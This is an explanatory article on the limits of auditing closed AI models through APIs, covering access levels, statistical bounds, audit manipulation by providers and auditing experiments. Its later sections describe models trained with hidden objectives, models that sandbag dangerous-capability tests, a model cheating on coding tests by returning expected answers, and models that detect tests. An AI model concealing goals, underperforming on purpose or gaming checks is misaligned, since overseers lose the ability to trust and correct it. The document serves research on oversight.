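# Checking closed AI models from outside: the limits of audits, and the use of internal benchmarks and comparison across models

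## What outsiders can and cannot see of a closed model

A closed model is an AI model whose developer keeps its weights private and lets outsiders use it only through the developer's or a cloud provider's service. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most of the strongest language models are closed, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Anyone with an account can send such a model text and read its replies, but hardly anyone outside the developer can inspect the model itself or read the records of how the developer built and tested it.

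In an audit, someone independent of the developer assesses the developer's claims, or assesses a model against a standard. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI companies today rely on public information and products that anyone can buy. How much such an assessment can establish depends on what the service exposes, and examining a single request is a good way to find out.

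Suppose a bank uses a closed model in its loan department. The bank's software sends the model a loan application and the bank's lending policy, and asks whether the application meets the policy, yes or no. The bank also has 400 past cases for which it already knows the right answer. Providers do sell products for this sort of work. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the general release in October 2026 of a "Decisions API" that turns text and images into typed answers.

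### One request, step by step

The bank uses the model through an API, an interface that lets its software send inputs to the model and receive outputs. The request contains the name of a model, the bank's instructions, the application and a few settings. The reply contains the answer, the name of a model and a count of tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and charge for text. The processing between request and reply happens on machines that the bank cannot inspect.

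The bank never receives the weights or the training data. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for a model it released in September 2026, lists the model's prices, maximum input size and knowledge cutoff (30 April 2026), but not the number of weights or the sources of the training text. The bank therefore cannot find out whether the model learned about lending from a regulator's handbook or from an internet forum.

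The model also does not read exactly what the bank sent. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that the company writes the customer's reasoning settings into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. The reply does not include that text. Customers seem to expect some of this. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, a user asked OpenAI for dated versions of GPT-5. The user was content for OpenAI's own instructions to stay secret and wanted only a version that would not change.

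Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the three large providers all withhold the full text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company does not expose the raw reasoning. Anthropic offers no setting that returns it, and Google outputs only summaries. Customers still pay for the full text. In one sample reply in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 billed output tokens are reasoning that the customer never sees. On its newer models, Anthropic leaves out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. A different model writes that summary, so a bank that switches summaries on is relying on a second closed model to describe the first model's reasoning. Anthropic also attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each reply, for the customer to send back in longer tasks. This copy passes through the bank's own servers, but the bank cannot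 read it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work, because Anthropic's filters can refuse the request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer pays for the refusal.

Outsiders are also losing access to token probabilities, which a language model assigns to every possible next token before it writes one. OpenAI warned customers moving to GPT-6 Astra that the model does not return these probabilities or accept custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how random each choice is. Anthropic's newest models also reject changes to temperature. So when the bank receives a "no", it cannot tell whether the model gave that word a probability of 99% or 51%. It also cannot lower the temperature to make the answers more repeatable.

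The model that the bank named may not be the one that answers. Providers run classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of misuse. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the API returns a refusal, and a customer who has opted in can have another Claude model answer instead. The reply then names the model that answered, but Anthropic does not publish its default routing in its model listing, so the customer can learn it only from individual replies. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, records which model served each answer. OpenAI sent some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2 when its detection systems suspected cybersecurity work. When OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained this rerouting, the company notified users of it only in a test version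 of one of its programs.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. One paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, disclosed that the service would weaken Fable's help with building frontier language models without users seeing it. The methods, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), were changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction) and light retraining of a small part of the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The policy lasted about a day. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and promised to send such requests openly to an older model. It noted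 the change on 11 June in the changelog of its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained the secrecy by arguing that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and catch fewer innocent requests. That may well be true, but outsiders knew about the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it in writing. Someone who received a deliberately weakened answer had no unweakened one to compare it with, and because the safeguard affected only three requests in ten thousand, few customers would have noticed a pattern.

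Outsiders also can't be sure that a model they have tested will stay the same. Providers offer snapshots, which are versions of a model that they promise to keep unchanged. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name, but makes no such promise for the router, the classifiers or the software that picks each token. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, without changing the models' names. Customers who send images, such as a bank that sends scanned payslips, would have had to read the changelog to learn of the fix and of OpenAI's advice to rerun their tests.

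Outsiders also see only the test results that the developer publishes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had tried Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 20 severe software vulnerabilities, and that the model beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI built that test, ran it and decided what to report. Brundage and colleagues observe that published results of this kind rarely include the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

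### Kinds of access

Researchers sort outside access by how much of this an assessor can get at. The table lists the usual terms, each with a question about the bank's model that an assessor could not answer with only the access in the row above.

| Access | What the assessor has | A question that it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to query the model and see its outputs, and nothing more | Does the answer change if only the applicant's name changes? |
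| Grey-box | Queries plus some internal signals, such as token probabilities | When the model answered "no", exactly how much probability did it give to "yes"? |
| White-box | The ability to inspect or modify the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes for one input) and the gradients (how far the output would shift if each number changed slightly) | Does the model form an internal estimate of the applicant's ethnicity, and does the answer change when the assessor suppresses it? |
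| Outside-the-box | Records about the model: training data, documentation, internal test results, deployment details | Did the developer test the model on credit decisions and leave a poor result out of its public report? |

The difference between the first two rows is as much about the number of calls needed as about what can be learned in principle. A bank with black-box access can send the same application many times and count the answers. If the model outputs "yes" half the time, a few dozen calls will reveal it. If it outputs "yes" once in 10,000 calls, the bank needs about 30,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. Token probabilities would give the rate directly, at least for a model that answers immediately. They are less informative for a model that reasons first, because the probability of the final word depends on the preceding reasoning, which may differ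 between runs.

Outside-the-box information, such as a developer's records, is a separate kind of access from access to a model's weights, not a higher level of it, and assessors can use each to check the other. An assessor could have all the weights and still not know which documents the model was trained on, while one who had only the records could not confirm that they describe the model now in service.

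The bank is near the bottom of this scale. GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities, and OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for it. The bank can only send queries and read the outputs, along with an optional summary of the reasoning. Even "black-box access to the model" slightly overstates the bank's access, because its queries go to a service that combines the model with routers, classifiers and hidden text. If an answer changes, the bank cannot tell which part of the service caused the change.

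### Who needs to know

An auditor, whether hired by a developer or sent by a government, has to reach a conclusion that other people can rely on, often about a whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. The access auditors get depends on what each developer agrees to, usually in a contract the public does not see.

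A customer organisation such as the bank has a narrower question, which is whether this service applies this lending policy correctly and will still do so next month. It cannot demand the model's weights and would probably have little use for them. Unlike most outside auditors, though, it has its own cases, staff who know the right answers, and the freedom to switch to another developer.

The loan applicant has the least information and may not even know that a model played a part in the decision. Testing the application in a public chatbot would prove little, because the applicant does not have the bank's instructions and the chatbot may well run a different model. OpenAI, for example, keeps a separate name in its API for the model behind ChatGPT, updates it regularly, and recommends other models to businesses. The safeguards differ as well. Anthropic's consumer apps by default move a blocked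 request to another model and show a notice, whereas API customers have to set this up themselves. Members of the public therefore depend on checks by the bank, auditors or the state.

### Why developers keep models closed

The most obvious reason for withholding information is commercial. Training methods and data are trade secrets, and a competitor can copy some of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs (distillation). Full reasoning text and token probabilities are more useful for this than answers alone. That is probably one reason providers withhold them, although OpenAI's changelog gave no reason for dropping the probabilities.

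Theft makes misuse harder to prevent, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot revoke their access. A developer that offers the model through an API keeps some control. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right in *Cybersecurity checks* to limit access to its strongest models for cyber work while it reviews suspicious activity. Some models already pose a danger. Fortune reported that Astra can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models, the family that includes Fable 5, too dangerous to release at all. It also cites misuse as its reason for showing summaries instead of raw reasoning.

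Privacy is another reason to limit outside access, since training data can contain personal details and a developer's logs contain what its customers typed. The bank itself would object if an auditor of the model could read its loan applications.

Critics suspect that safety sometimes serves as cover for the commercial motive. Goldman reported that after the Fable 5 episode Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the hidden limits strengthened the case that AI safety is hype in the service of monopoly. Even if that goes too far, outsiders will find it hard to separate the two motives, because a limit on helping to build frontier models protects Anthropic's market position whether or not it also improves safety.

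The good reasons for keeping a model closed do not justify closing it completely. Theft, misuse and privacy are strong reasons not to hand out copies, but weaker reasons not to let a few people examine the model on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, which is one of the arrangements that Brundage and colleagues propose. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and to the security testers they pay to break into their systems. Each extra person with access adds some risk of a leak, and the proposal depends on keeping that risk small. It would still do little for the bank, which will not be given this access.

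### Two substitutes

The bank can test the service with an internal benchmark, which is a test set with a scoring rule that an organisation builds from its own tasks and keeps private. The 400 past applications already give the bank most of one. It can send them through the API exactly as it would send new ones, and count how often the model's "yes" or "no" matches the known answer. The test needs no cooperation from the developer, and it measures the whole service, including the hidden parts, on the task the bank cares about. The bank can repeat it whenever it suspects the service has changed. But the score does not show why the model made any particular error, and it applies only to applications that resemble the 400.

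The other substitute is cross-model comparison, which means giving the same inputs to models from several developers and comparing the outputs. It works on new applications, for which nobody has the answer yet. The bank could also send each application to a second developer's model and pass it to a loan officer whenever the two models disagree. Like any second opinion, this is most useful when the two sources tend to make different mistakes. If both models misread the same clause of the lending policy in the same way, they give the same wrong answer and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. How often this false agreement happens depends on error correlation, the degree to which two models fail on the same items more often than they would by chance.

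## What testing by queries alone can establish

Suppose the bank sends its 400 past applications to the model and every answer is right. The model may still make mistakes on new applications, because a model with a low error rate will often answer 400 cases correctly. A short calculation shows how high that rate could be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the model's true failure rate, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen request. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper bound on p is the value at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent tests with no failures is about 3/n, a result statisticians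 call the rule of three.

The bank's 400 clean cases therefore can't rule out an error rate as high as 0.75%, or one application in 133. A thousand clean tests can't rule out a rate as high as 0.3%, which at a million requests a day is 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. The 0.3% bound means that if the true rate were higher, a clean run of 1,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%.

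Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests takes about three million tests with no failures, and someone has to know the right answer to each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, and cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

Safety test sets are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to eight collections of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. If a model refuses every prompt in a set of 520, the upper bound on its compliance rate is 0.57%. For the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. A model that complied with one harmful request in 1,000 would still have a 73% chance of refusing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

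The rule also requires independent tests. If a tester asks 50 questions 20 times each, and the model gets each question consistently right or consistently wrong, the 1,000 results carry no more information than 50, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Developers' reports don't always include enough detail for readers to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' published results of zero or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Google counted a challenge as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A 0% reported without the number of tests may be a small number rounded down. The study selected one claim per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

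### When live inputs differ from the tests

The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Last year's loan applications are a fair guide to next month's if the bank keeps lending to the same sort of people, but a poor one if it starts lending to a new group, such as farmers.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow but its owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. If one test drive in 10,000 involves snow and the tester makes 1,000 drives, there is a 90% chance that none of them has any snow. A car that handles snow well and a car that always crashes in it would then produce identical records. Srivastava proves that no method of analysing the records can avoid this problem. In the worst case, the average error in the estimated risk is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where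 m is the number of tests, ε is how often the difficult input comes up in testing, δ is how often it comes up in use, and L is the gap in failure rate between difficult and ordinary inputs. For the owner in the snow, with δ and L both close to 1, this minimum error is about 23 percentage points.

The proof assumes that the tester draws inputs at random and that the good and bad cars behave identically except in snow. A tester who thinks of snow can drive the car in it, so the result matters most for conditions nobody has thought of. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain harmful behaviour that no feasible amount of querying would reveal.

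Even a fair sample can miss failures that cluster on rare inputs. Suppose that 0.3% of the bank's applicants are paid in a foreign currency and that the model misreads every one of their applications. There is a 30% chance that the bank's 400 cases include none of them. The bound is still correct for the average error rate over all applicants, but the error rate for this group is 100%, and the average will rise if the bank starts to advertise abroad. To learn anything about the group's error rate, the bank has to test the group separately, and 20 cases without an error would only lower the bound to about 14%.

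OpenAI holds both test inputs and live ones, and has measured how far apart they can be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. It compares live misbehaviour with results on the company's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real requests that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content on 6.7% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.11% of live replies. This gap is unsurprising because OpenAI had picked the prompts for being hard. The prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model would be better or worse than the last, which is more worrying. In 13 cases where the live rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the direction of change in 7, about as well as chance. For extremist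 content, every model scored 0.0% on the prompts, while the live rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The researchers did much better when they took a random sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply, which gave the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. But this method missed badly once, predicting that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the live figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live service. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error in the predicted rates grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate.

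### Same answers, different mechanisms

A perfect score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Say the lending policy requires an income of at least three times the repayments. One model might work out the ratio, while another might have learned that successful applicants tend to give a work email address. If the applicants who meet the income requirement are exactly the ones who give a work email address in all 400 cases, both models score 100%.

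The bank could separate these two by writing an application with a high income and no work address. But each new test rules out only the explanations that predict a different answer. With 1,000 possible applications and 400 known answers, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer the rest. Nearly all of them are absurd, and testers dismiss them by assuming that the model treats similar applications alike. That is usually reasonable, but the outputs alone don't prove it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence classes to make the general point that a finite set of observations can only narrow the possible explanations to a group that all fit.

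Even testing every possible input would not necessarily show how a model produces its outputs. A pocket calculator could multiply 6 by 7 through repeated addition or by looking up the answer in a stored table, and somebody who only presses the keys can't tell which. If two mechanisms agree on every input, a customer may not care which one the model uses. The difference matters when the developer modifies the model, because the same change can affect the two mechanisms differently.

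### When the provider knows that it is being audited

The discussion so far has assumed that the provider answers the tester as it answers everyone else. Regulators can't count on that because, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out, they usually have to announce an audit in advance. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. The company ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than Japanese users did.

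*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how many answers a provider must change to pass a fairness audit it would otherwise fail. The audit measures the demographic parity gap, which is the approval rate in one group minus the approval rate in another, and the provider passes if the gap's absolute value is at most a tolerance ε. The theorem assumes that the auditor sees only yes-or-no answers, and that the provider recognises the audit queries and can change any answer. If the unaltered answers have a gap d with |d| > ε, the provider must change at least (|d| − ε) × n_min answers, rounded up, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. This is because changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by at most 1/n_min.

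For example, suppose an audit tests a model on 200 men and 200 women and allows their approval rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The model approves 60% of the men and 49% of the women, so it should fail by one point. If the provider changes the results for two women from refusal to approval, the gap shrinks to exactly 10 points and the model passes.

Auditors can counter this by planting queries whose honest answers they already know, perhaps from asking them through an ordinary account. In the example above, 50 planted queries would catch the provider about 18% of the time if each had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set of queries and using cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads. They calculate that this often doubles the chance of detection. But their theorem gives a number of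 changes that is enough to pass with high probability, and a provider willing to take more risk could make fewer, so the real advantage may be smaller.

Other results show the value of information that the provider doesn't control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one channel cannot detect any manipulation that meets the threshold if the provider knows the queries and the measure. A second channel, such as the screens that ordinary users see, makes detection possible. In a simulation on census data, 127 cross-checks out of 750 allowed queries caught manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor's own reference data must also stay secret, because a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, as the 2025 paper by Garcia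 Bourrée and colleagues shows. The bank therefore has a good reason to keep its internal benchmark private.

Even if a provider answers honestly during an audit, it can change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that may swap models after the audit as long as the new one gives the same answers to the audited queries. If the provider's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, querying 4% of each group only narrows the range of possible future gaps between the groups from a width of 2 to 1.92, and no method of choosing queries does better than choosing at random. The assumption is extreme, since it means that the answer to one application can't help predict the answer to the next. A real provider also wants its model to be accurate, but the paper extends the result to models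 that can fit arbitrary answers on a limited set of inputs and stay accurate elsewhere. Its experiments used decision trees and other small models, not language models.

The bank can disguise its tests more easily than a regulator can, because it is an ordinary customer. If it mixes old applications in with new ones, the provider would struggle to tell them apart and has little reason to try. Some language models detect signs of a test without any help from their developer, but real applications should contain fewer of those signs than invented ones.

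### The case for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that queries are too weak a basis for the audits that governments have begun to call for. They list five weaknesses of black-box audits:

- There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors fall back on guesses about which ones matter, and miss unusual failures.
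- Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, for example the model without its input and output filters.
- The results depend on how the auditor writes the queries, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs without fixing the flaw.
- Explanations that auditors work out from inputs and outputs often get the causes wrong, and a language model's account of its own reasoning tends to be unfaithful.
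- A failed test gives little guidance on how to repair the system.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to find small changes to an input that push the model towards a failure, which replaces much of the guesswork. Altering the activations can also provoke failures that are hard to trigger with text, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training has suppressed but not removed. An auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent, which queries are bad at providing. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If an auditor finds no trace in the model's activations of whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against flattery than any number of even-handed replies. It is still not proof, because the model may store the information in a form the auditor's tools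 miss, and Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect.

Auditors can use outside-the-box information to answer different questions. They can check training data for abusive or copyrighted material, and use internal test results to see where the developer has already looked, so that they can look elsewhere. Design records can help them determine whether a developer caused a problem by cutting corners. To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, which Brundage and colleagues also suggest, or use a special API to run white-box tools without copying the weights.

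The paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much more an auditor finds with each kind of access. Some of its evidence also supports testing from outside. People who write hostile prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers of language models, and researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore find many failures, but it is much harder for them to show that none remain.

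### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms through her own company, replied to the paper in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She said the paper was wrong about all five weaknesses, though for three of them she accepted the fact and denied only that it was a weakness.

Her main argument is that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find and repair the faulty part, because an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. This is convincing when the question is whether a lender treats women worse than men, but less so when the developer's claim is about one part of the system. For example, if a filter blocks every dangerous request, an auditor who can test only the whole service learns nothing about how the model would behave if someone stole it and ran it without the filter.

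Similarly, she doesn't care about a system's underlying reasoning if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. Outcomes are what matter to people the system has already judged. But the model that relies on work email addresses would pass every test until the bank began lending to people without one. Monthly tests would catch the problem, but only after the model had refused some of those people. Casper and colleagues also note that some applicants in the European Union may have a legal right to an explanation, which a table of approval rates doesn't provide.

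On the first weakness, O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess at inputs. She uses every historical record she can get and looks at how the system treated real people. That deals with several of the problems above, because the inputs came from real use and the provider made the decisions before it knew of any audit. A lender with a million past decisions can also measure rare errors and small groups far better than one with 400 test cases.

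But those records come from the companies she audits, or from regulators who force companies to hand them over. She has more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because a log of past decisions is outside-the-box information about the deployment. Her reply is a good defence of auditing without the weights, but not of auditing by queries alone, and it doesn't apply to a model that has no history yet.

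*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It argues for queries because an auditor can repeat them cheaply and use them to test any kind of model, including in situations that haven't arisen yet. But it goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The work on manipulation shows that this is true only if the provider treats the auditor like any other user.

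### Questions that queries can settle

Queries work best when the tester can name the outcome, the group of people and the use. The bank can name all three, and the table shows how much its queries can establish.

| Question about the bank's service | Can queries settle it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does it approve men and women at similar rates on last year's applications? | Yes, within sampling error | The bank has the applications and can count the answers |
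| Does changing only the applicant's name change the answer? | Yes, for applications like those tested | The bank can send matched pairs; 1,000 pairs with no difference put the rate below about 0.3% |
| Does it make fewer than one error per million applications? | Not in practice | The bank would need about three million clean tests with known answers |
| Why did it refuse this applicant? | Only in part | Queries show which edits would have changed the answer, but several mechanisms could produce the same pattern |
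| How will it handle a type of loan that the bank doesn't yet offer? | Only for cases that the bank can write in advance | Real applicants may differ from the invented ones |

Judging a whole model is harder, because the same model also writes code and answers medical questions, so an auditor has no single list of requests to sample from. The most important failures, such as helping someone build a weapon, are rare in ordinary traffic and happen when people try to cause them. Those people choose their inputs, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that the model will resist them. The argument for deeper access is strongest for these failures.

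## Experiments that vary what the auditor can see

Casper and colleagues and O'Neil disagree about how much an auditor misses by working from outputs alone, but neither side measured it. Researchers can measure it by training a flaw into a model on purpose and asking auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Since the researchers know the flaw, they can count how often auditors miss it, and if they include some models without flaws, they can count false alarms too. Comparing auditors with different access to the same model shows how much each kind of access helps.

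### A hidden objective, hunted by people and then by AI agents

The first well-known exercise of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that scores replies during training. The model had learned from made-up documents that reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and it acted on most of them when answering users. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

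Training data seems to have mattered most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that success at this task had depended crucially on access to that data. Some tools for reading the model's internals had also led to the answer, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the documents behind it. The early results are therefore better evidence for the value of outside-the-box information than for the value of white-box access alone.

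People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Newer experiments mostly use AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same flawed model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the 2025 paper. In some runs the agent could use a natural language autoencoder, a new tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which pushes the descriptions to carry information about the activation.

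Without the training data, auditors with this tool found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for auditors with only other tools. That is a clear gain, but auditors with the tool still failed in most runs. The tool also barely increased the number of odd behaviours they spotted. Auditors who could search the text from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the made-up documents almost at once, and the tool gave them no further help. Auditors who also had the data from the later stages did worse, because they mostly searched that data.

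### Fifty-six flawed models

A result from one flawed model may not carry over to others. *AuditBench* contains 56 flawed models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours. These include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked. The auditor was an agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and ended each attempt with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

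| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the auditor needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The ability to send messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | Control over the raw text that the model reads | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | Control over the raw text that the model reads | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | Control over the start of the reply | 51.6% |
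| The same three tools without a helper | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Access to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs. This seems to support O'Neil. White-box tools, which read or changed the activations, helped with some models. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that researchers can label. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with one of the black-box tools. No white-box tool helped the agent discover the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers.

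The ranking depends heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. The best tools helped most on models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour, and much less on those trained on examples. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

The results also depend on the auditor's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence that its tools had turned up. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. One target model cheated on impossible coding problems by returning the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder turned up features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might learn much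 more from the same activations, so these figures are weak evidence that activations contain little useful information.

The best tools need control over the exact text that reaches the model. A provider that assembles the final prompt itself may not give a customer such as the bank this control, in which case the bank's position is closer to the first row of the table. The benchmark also does not show how often an auditor with these tools would flag a sound model as faulty, because a success needed only one right guess in ten.

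### An exercise that counted false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, so that a test for dangerous abilities gives a falsely low score. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. A second team of three or four people had to determine which ones sandbagged.

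In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones as sandbagging. The probes pointed to one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust them.

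In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to bring a sandbagging model up to its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, because they can train it first and then measure it. Outsiders without fine-tuning access, such as the bank, can't do this.

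The exercise used only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. But it shows that skilled auditors with access to activations can do worse than chance when someone is trying to fool them.

### Auditing clinical models through queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a larger blind test in November 2026, in which a closed language model audited much simpler programs. They trained four kinds of model on data from 19,435 stroke patients in a public trial: logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They trained each kind to predict death within six months and, separately, death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. Each model calculated a patient's risk from 25 facts about the patient.

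Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each clean model, 24 in all. They measured the flaws in log-odds, the scale on which these models add up evidence. A shift of 1 moves a 50% risk to either 73% or 27%.

- Eight copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients, by 1 in log-odds.
- Eight reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age.
- Eight had an implausible jump of 1, up or down, at some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

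GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and request predictions for any patients it made up, but it could not see the weights. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging before the first run, and a program applied them.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%, wider than it would be for 72 independent runs, because the three runs on each model always agreed and so gave little more information than one run. All three misses were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversed effect. An audit script by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing what to look for and gave it a list of the established risk factors.

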